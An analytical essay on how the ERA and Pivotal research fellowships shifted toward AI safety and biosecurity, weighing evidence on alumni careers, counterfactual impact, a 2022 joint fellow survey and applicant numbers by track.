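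Finally, Pivotal argues that biological defences would be unusually valuable if built soon. It expects a dangerous period, somewhere in the next 3 to 15 years, in which the means to do harm arrive sooner than the means to stop it. After that, a sufficiently advanced and well-behaved AI might run biological defences for us, or a hostile one might make them irrelevant.

Pivotal raised two doubts about the plan. AI might help defenders substantially before it helps attackers, in which case Pivotal has overstated the urgency. The field is also so small that it may not have enough senior people to mentor a large cohort every year. The second doubt is awkward because the same shortage of people makes the fellowship attractive.

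### Does AI make other work pointless?

Pivotal cites Clatterbuck and Maas to show that biodefence still makes sense if advanced AI arrives soon. Their essay, *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, comes from a research team at Rethink Priorities and answers three common arguments: that a well-behaved AI will solve our other problems, that a hostile one will kill us anyway, and that AI will change so much that we should wait before working on anything else.

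They reply that solutions often depend on politics and culture as well as intelligence, and that even if there is, say, a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, work on other problems still matters in the other 90% of cases. A field that pauses also loses its expertise and may have nobody left when people need it. Biosecurity systems for tracking disease and cooperating across borders might also be useful in an AI crisis.

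The point about lost expertise applies best to the closed tracks. If nobody trains new people in nuclear or climate risk for several years, reopening a track will be harder, because past fellows often become the next research managers, as they did at ERA in 2023.

But Clatterbuck and Maas were answering a stronger claim than ERA's. They asked whether AI makes other work nearly useless, and explicitly left aside whether AI work is more valuable. A commenter objected that its greater value was the main argument for putting AI first, and Clatterbuck and Maas agreed that this was an important question they had not tried to settle. ERA needed only the weaker claim that AI work is more valuable, so it could accept everything in the essay and still prefer AI.

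The essay's advice to compare individual projects, rather than favour or dismiss whole fields, does count against ERA. A fellowship could follow that advice by having one general pool of applicants, or by letting the size of each track vary with the quality of its applicants. The second approach would have allowed ERA to take mostly AI fellows in 2024 and still accept an outstanding nuclear project.

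Another commenter on the essay argued that AI could make nuclear war and pandemics more likely, which would be a reason to keep funding work on both. The commenter also believed that funding for existential risks other than AI had "fallen dramatically". The authors said they were not experts on this, so the remark is weak evidence. If it is right, though, other programmes are less likely to take up the fields that ERA and Pivotal dropped.

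Both organisations now justify their biosecurity work largely by its connection to AI. ERA says its fellowship addresses biological risks "amplified" by recent advances in AI, and Pivotal calls biodefence a hedge for scenarios where AI makes biological attacks easier.

Neither fellowship has gone back to the older view that an existential risk programme should cover pandemics simply because they are one of the main risks.

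Nuclear risk could return by the same route, as Chicago's interest in its overlap with AI suggests. Climate change would be harder to bring back this way, because its link to AI is less direct. So far neither has returned. ERA lists its focus areas as technical AI safety, AI governance, technical AI governance, AI security and biosecurity. ERA's *Careers* page says that it has grown from one annual fellowship in 2025 to at least five programmes a year, and the ones it names are about AI or biosecurity. ERA has therefore had room to expand, and has chosen to do so in these two subjects.

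Pivotal's position is similar. According to Pivotal's (2026) advertisement for an information session, its main summer 2026 fellowship still covered AI-Bio alongside technical safety, governance and technical governance. For the next round, Häberli, who posts as Tobias H, advertises 15 weeks of "AI safety research" in London from 18 January, the same day ERA's winter fellowship begins.

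## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

### Whether the AI fellows did better

In 2024, ERA offered one figure to support its claim that its AI alumni had done especially well. Of six former fellows whose stories it had published, four had carried on with AI safety projects after the fellowship.

ERA had written those stories to help applicants judge whether the programme suited them. It warned in the same post that the stories were not "a representative sample" and did not prove that the fellowship had an impact.

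The figure is also only the share of stories that ERA gave to AI fellows. Four of the six people had worked on AI as fellows, and all four were still doing something related to AI when ERA wrote about them. To find out whether AI fellows did better than the others, ERA would have needed to count how many fellows from each track found relevant work, including everyone it didn't write about.

The stories themselves provide little evidence in AI's favour. ERA wrote them soon after the 2023 fellowship, when most of the AI fellows had not yet settled into a career. Iyngkarran Kumar was about to spend a year as a research assistant at the Transformative Futures Institute. Claire Dennis was looking for posts at the United Nations and in the US government, and Catherine Brewer was about to start the last year of a degree. Charlie Harrison, who had studied whether protests could slow AI, was unsure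 whether to stay in the field.

Sarah Weiler, a nuclear fellow from 2022, already had a job analysing conflict risks for the European Commission. Staff from CSER and ALLFED, a non-profit that plans for food supply after a catastrophe, had also approached Weiler about a joint project on nuclear risk. The sixth person, Ximena, was finishing a master's degree and hoped to work on catastrophic climate risk.

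ERA conceded part of this in its reply to Moritz, saying that the four stories showed "little about fellows from other cause areas". It took the stories as a sign that AI offered newcomers unusually good openings.

Moritz was still sceptical. He was almost certainly Moritz von Knebel, a 2022 fellow whose staff profile at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, *Moritz von Knebel*, mentions that he previously led AI governance research projects. He recalled that the AI fellows were significantly more senior on average than the others, and that some had several years of work experience, which would probably make it easier to find work in any field. There were also many more AI fellows, so a simple count of successes would favour AI. AI jobs had also multiplied over the previous year.

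Moritz also questioned whether "engaging in AI Safety projects" was a good measure of success. A nuclear fellow who went on to advise a government on arms control would count as a failure by that standard. Moritz was still proud of the AI track's fellows, and thought that helping some of them find jobs might have been the most useful thing Moritz did at ERA.

The former research manager for climate change, who raised similar doubts, was probably Gideon Futerman. Futerman was one of only two climate fellows to speak at the 2022 symposium, and in March 2023 advertised that summer's climate places in *Existential Risk Alliance Summer Research Fellowship* (Futerman, 2023). If the manager was Futerman, the comment about the value of mixed cohorts came from someone who co-wrote ERA's 2023 review, so the comment and the review are not independent evidence.

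The climate manager mainly argued that there were too few people to compare. Five of the seven climate fellows had taken part just the summer before, and only about three of them had since been free to take a job for more than three months. Even among all seven, one job offer changes the success rate by 14 percentage points.

The manager also said that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one unnamed field other than AI had jobs or PhD offers in projects on existential risk from AI. The manager thought this was about as good as the AI track's record that year. The whole cohort had about 24 people, so the 75% was probably three people out of four.

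This weakens the claim that AI fellows had a special advantage. But it suggests that some people who trained in other fields found their best opportunities in AI, which is close to ERA's argument. It gives no sign that the track was producing specialists in its own subject.

### Later records of where alumni went

ERA said in 2023 that it was doing an in-house impact evaluation and might publish it. Shiralkar, who posts as nandini, had listed the evaluation as a planned topic in that year's series. ERA does not appear to have released the evaluation, which could settle much of the argument if it compares the tracks.

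ERA has since published mostly promotional material. In September 2025, it featured two alumni on its website, both from AI governance. By December 2026, ERA's *Alumni outcomes* counted more than 200 fellows across all its programmes and named 27 who were working to reduce risks from frontier AI. It gave no placement rate, and because the 27 were chosen for their AI work, the list can't show what happened to people who stayed in other fields.

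The list is more useful when set beside the 2022 symposium programme that Aldred published. Seven of that year's speakers appear on it, and only three of them had been in the AI track:

| Fellow | Track in 2022 | Employer on ERA's 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Davies | AI | UK AI Security Institute |
| Catherine Brewer | AI | Coefficient Giving |
| Pranav Gade | AI | Conjecture |
| Hamza Chaudhry | Biosecurity | Future of Life Institute |
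| Oscar Delaney | Biosecurity | Institute for AI Policy & Strategy |
| Carson Ezell | Miscellaneous and meta | Harvard University |
| Moritz von Knebel | Miscellaneous and meta | Institute for Law & AI |

Three of the six AI speakers are on the list, as are four of the fifteen speakers from other tracks. ERA picked the names and some of the details may be old, so these figures are not success rates. For example, ERA lists Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but its profile of Dennis gives Microsoft as the employer. Still, a summer on DNA screening or space governance did not stop people from moving into AI. For a programme that wants more people in AI safety, this is a modest argument for admitting good applicants from other fields.

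Pivotal has published somewhat more about its alumni, but again no placement rate. In spring 2026, it said that some of its 129 alumni had gone to GovAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. It said a handful had founded organisations, including Catalyze Impact, and others had started PhDs. Fellows rated the programme 8.8 out of 10 for quality, but Pivotal cautioned that satisfaction scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact.

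Pivotal also pays for some fellows to continue their projects for up to six months. In November 2025, it said that around 70% of recent fellows had done so. In its next call, it gave an acceptance rate of about 90% for extensions in the latest cohort, which appears to be the share of requests that succeeded rather than the share of fellows who continued. Both figures show that Pivotal thought the projects worth continuing, but not that another employer wanted the fellows.

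The broadest data come from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine AI-related fellowships, including ERA and Pivotal. Clay estimated that about four in five were still working in AI safety. The estimate pools all nine programmes. It also leaves out anyone who doesn't list the fellowship on LinkedIn, so it may miss people who have left the field. Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide who counted, and called the results "directional".

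Clay's counts of people who did more than one fellowship rely less on judgement. Of the 84 ERA alumni in the data, 17 (20%) did another fellowship afterwards, as did 10 of the 67 Pivotal alumni (15%). The average across all nine programmes was 11%. ERA's strongest link was with GovAI, and 13 people had done both.

Many ERA fellows went on to another temporary position. This isn't necessarily a bad outcome, since changing careers can take more than a couple of months and GovAI's fellowship is probably aimed at somewhat more experienced people. But counting another fellowship as a success will make the job market look better than it is.

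Another problem is that not every job in AI reduces risk. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni, around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams. One commenter wanted a breakdown by company and role, because such jobs could affect whether a fellowship does good overall. ERA's critics did not raise this in 2024, but it is a reasonable concern about any programme that judges itself by placements.

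### Whether they would have got there anyway

A fellowship can place many people in good jobs and still change few careers. ERA recognised this in its 2023 theory of change, which aimed to "counterfactually impact" the careers of its fellows. The number of careers changed is roughly:

careers changed = fellows × share who find relevant work × share of those who would not have found it otherwise

Suppose, as an invented example, that ERA takes ten AI fellows and ten climate fellows. Eight of the AI fellows find relevant work, but 70% of them would have done so anyway, so the programme changes 2.4 careers on average. Four of the climate fellows find relevant work, but only 20% of them would have done so anyway, so the programme changes 3.2 careers on average, a third more than in the AI track.

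The AI track would instead come out ahead if fewer than 60% of its successful fellows would have succeeded anyway and nothing else changed. It would also do more good overall if each changed career in AI were worth at least 1.34 times as much as one in climate. ERA presumably thought AI careers were worth more, but it has never published an estimate of either number.

The climate manager suspected that the first version of the example was roughly right, and knew of a few rejected applicants who had apparently gone into AI safety anyway. Some of the other tracks attracted people with less background in existential risk, so the fellowship might have changed their plans more, although the results would also have varied more.

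The manager's other reason was that if an AI fellow had not taken a job, the next candidate might have been only slightly worse. In that case the fellowship changes the fellow's career but adds little to the field. This is probably a bigger problem where many qualified people compete for each job. A very small field may have no second candidate, but it may also have no jobs to fill.

Individual fellows have described large effects in more than one field. Kumar thought it "highly likely" that the job at the Transformative Futures Institute would not have happened without ERA. Weiler said much the same about the nuclear project with CSER and ALLFED. These accounts are believable, but they come from people ERA chose to feature, so they don't show how common such effects were.

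ERA could have collected better evidence when it selected fellows. According to *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023), it decided not to ask applicants what they would do if rejected, because the question would have rewarded them for making their alternatives sound worse. The same post suggests that favouring people without other good options might increase ERA's counterfactual impact. This is sensible in principle, but hard to do if applicants know that a weak alternative helps them.

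Following up rejected applicants would avoid that problem. ERA interviewed 80 people in 2023 and took 31, which left about 49 who had come fairly close. It scored each of them on their application and interview, so comparing the careers of rejected applicants and fellows with similar scores would give a much better idea of what the programme changed. Each track would have only a few people, so ERA would probably have to combine several years to compare climate with AI.

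### The 2022 joint survey

The best available evidence on alternatives is a survey that CERI, CHERI and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran together in 2022. They asked fellows the same questions at the start, middle and end of the summer. The programmes differed a lot in how selective they were:

| Programme | Applications | Fellows | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERI | About 325 | 33 | 10% |
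| CHERI | About 80 | 21 | 26% |
| CERI | About 650 | 24 | 4% |

Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one survey round, but only 20 completed all three. Fifty answered the last round, and the organisers could match only 25 of those to answers from the first. Any finding about how individuals changed therefore rests on about a third of the fellows. The person who analysed the results had helped design CERI's application process and declared this as a conflict of interest.

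At the start, fellows said what they would have done without a place. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to existential risk, independent research or study, nothing related to their career, or a job in effective altruism that was not about existential risk. The programmes seem to have changed what many fellows did that summer. These answers don't show whether the programmes also changed what fellows did in later years, because someone who would have spent July on an ordinary internship might still have joined an AI safety organisation after graduating.

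The survey also asked fellows for the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average was around 0.8 at the start and had not measurably risen by the end. On the face of it, this is disappointing for programmes meant mainly to launch careers.

One explanation is that 0.8 leaves little room for improvement. Another is that fellows already knew they had a place when they gave their first answer, so that answer may have included the benefit they expected from the fellowship. A fellowship could also help people get better jobs in a field they had already chosen, without making them any more likely to stay in it. Fellows considered networking one of the most valuable parts of the summer. Those who attended at least partly in person left with about ten people they felt able to ask for a career favour, compared with about four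 for remote fellows.

CHERI's fellows started about one standard deviation below the others and changed their minds more. Four became much less likely to expect a career in existential risk, but the survey's largest increase was also at CHERI.

Naomi Nederlof, CHERI's founder, said some of this was deliberate. CHERI had chosen some applicants because they knew less about existential risk, and had found most of them through Swiss university newsletters. She saw them as "high-risk/high-reward" and expected to make more difference to them than to committed people who could probably get into a similar programme. This is the climate manager's argument in practice, and the wider spread of answers roughly fits it. But the survey does not show that CHERI's approach worked better on average.

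An organiser of the University of Chicago's fellowship reported a more encouraging result from a separate survey. About two-thirds of its 2022 fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk. Those who had not known about existential risk came to see work on it as much more important, and many said they intended to do it. What fellows say they intend at the end of an enjoyable summer is weak evidence of the careers they will choose, but it suggests that newcomers have more room to change.

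The organisers published the career estimates by programme, not by track, so we can't tell whether AI fellows had better alternatives than climate or nuclear fellows. The survey makes it plausible that a programme gains something by taking less committed people, but it doesn't show that those people are more common outside AI. An AI-only programme could look for newcomers too.

### What applicants and fellows preferred

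Demand for AI places was already strong before ERA dropped everything else. In 2023, OscarD counted 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied to more than one track. The figures for the separate tracks add up to 627:

| Track | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 167 | 27% |
| Technical AI safety | 127 | 20% |
| Climate change | 100 | 16% |
| Biosecurity | 96 | 15% |
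| Miscellaneous and meta | 86 | 14% |
| Nuclear | 51 | 8% |

The two AI tracks together received 294 applications, almost three times as many as climate change and nearly six times as many as nuclear risk. But the other four tracks received 333, slightly more than half of the total, so ERA turned away a lot of potential applicants when it closed those tracks.

The numbers depended partly on advertising. Futerman advertised the climate places in a geoengineering discussion group, noting that earlier fellows had studied ways to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Similar outreach might have raised the figures for nuclear risk or biosecurity too. Some people were also accepted in a field that did not match their career plans, so even a successful application did not always show what someone wanted to do.

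The number of applications also doesn't show how good the applicants were. ERA took five climate fellows from 100 applications, the same rate as for the whole programme. It decided how many places each field would get partly by comparing the quality of applicants, so it evidently found enough good climate candidates to fill a proportionate share of places. But those comparisons were subjective, and ERA had planned from the start to take three or four people in each field.

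Demand alone doesn't explain which subjects came back, either. Climate change had slightly more applicants than biosecurity in 2023, but only biosecurity has since returned.

In the joint survey, fellows ranked the greatest existential risks to civilisation at the start and end of the summer. AI clearly led both times, and climate change fell during the programme. The pattern was weaker but still present when lower-ranked risks also received some credit.

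This is some evidence that people who spent a summer around the subject came to see climate change as less of an existential risk. They may have heard good arguments or adopted the views of the people around them. The comparison could also be misleading if different people answered the first and last rounds. A fellow can also think AI is the greatest danger but be better suited to work on another one.

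Climate's ranking fell while the programmes still covered several risks, and some biosecurity and miscellaneous fellows later went into AI. This suggests that a broad fellowship was already moving some people towards AI. ERA could reasonably conclude that it should have started them in AI. Someone who preferred the old programme could reply that it let people compare the options first, and that those who chose AI better understood why.
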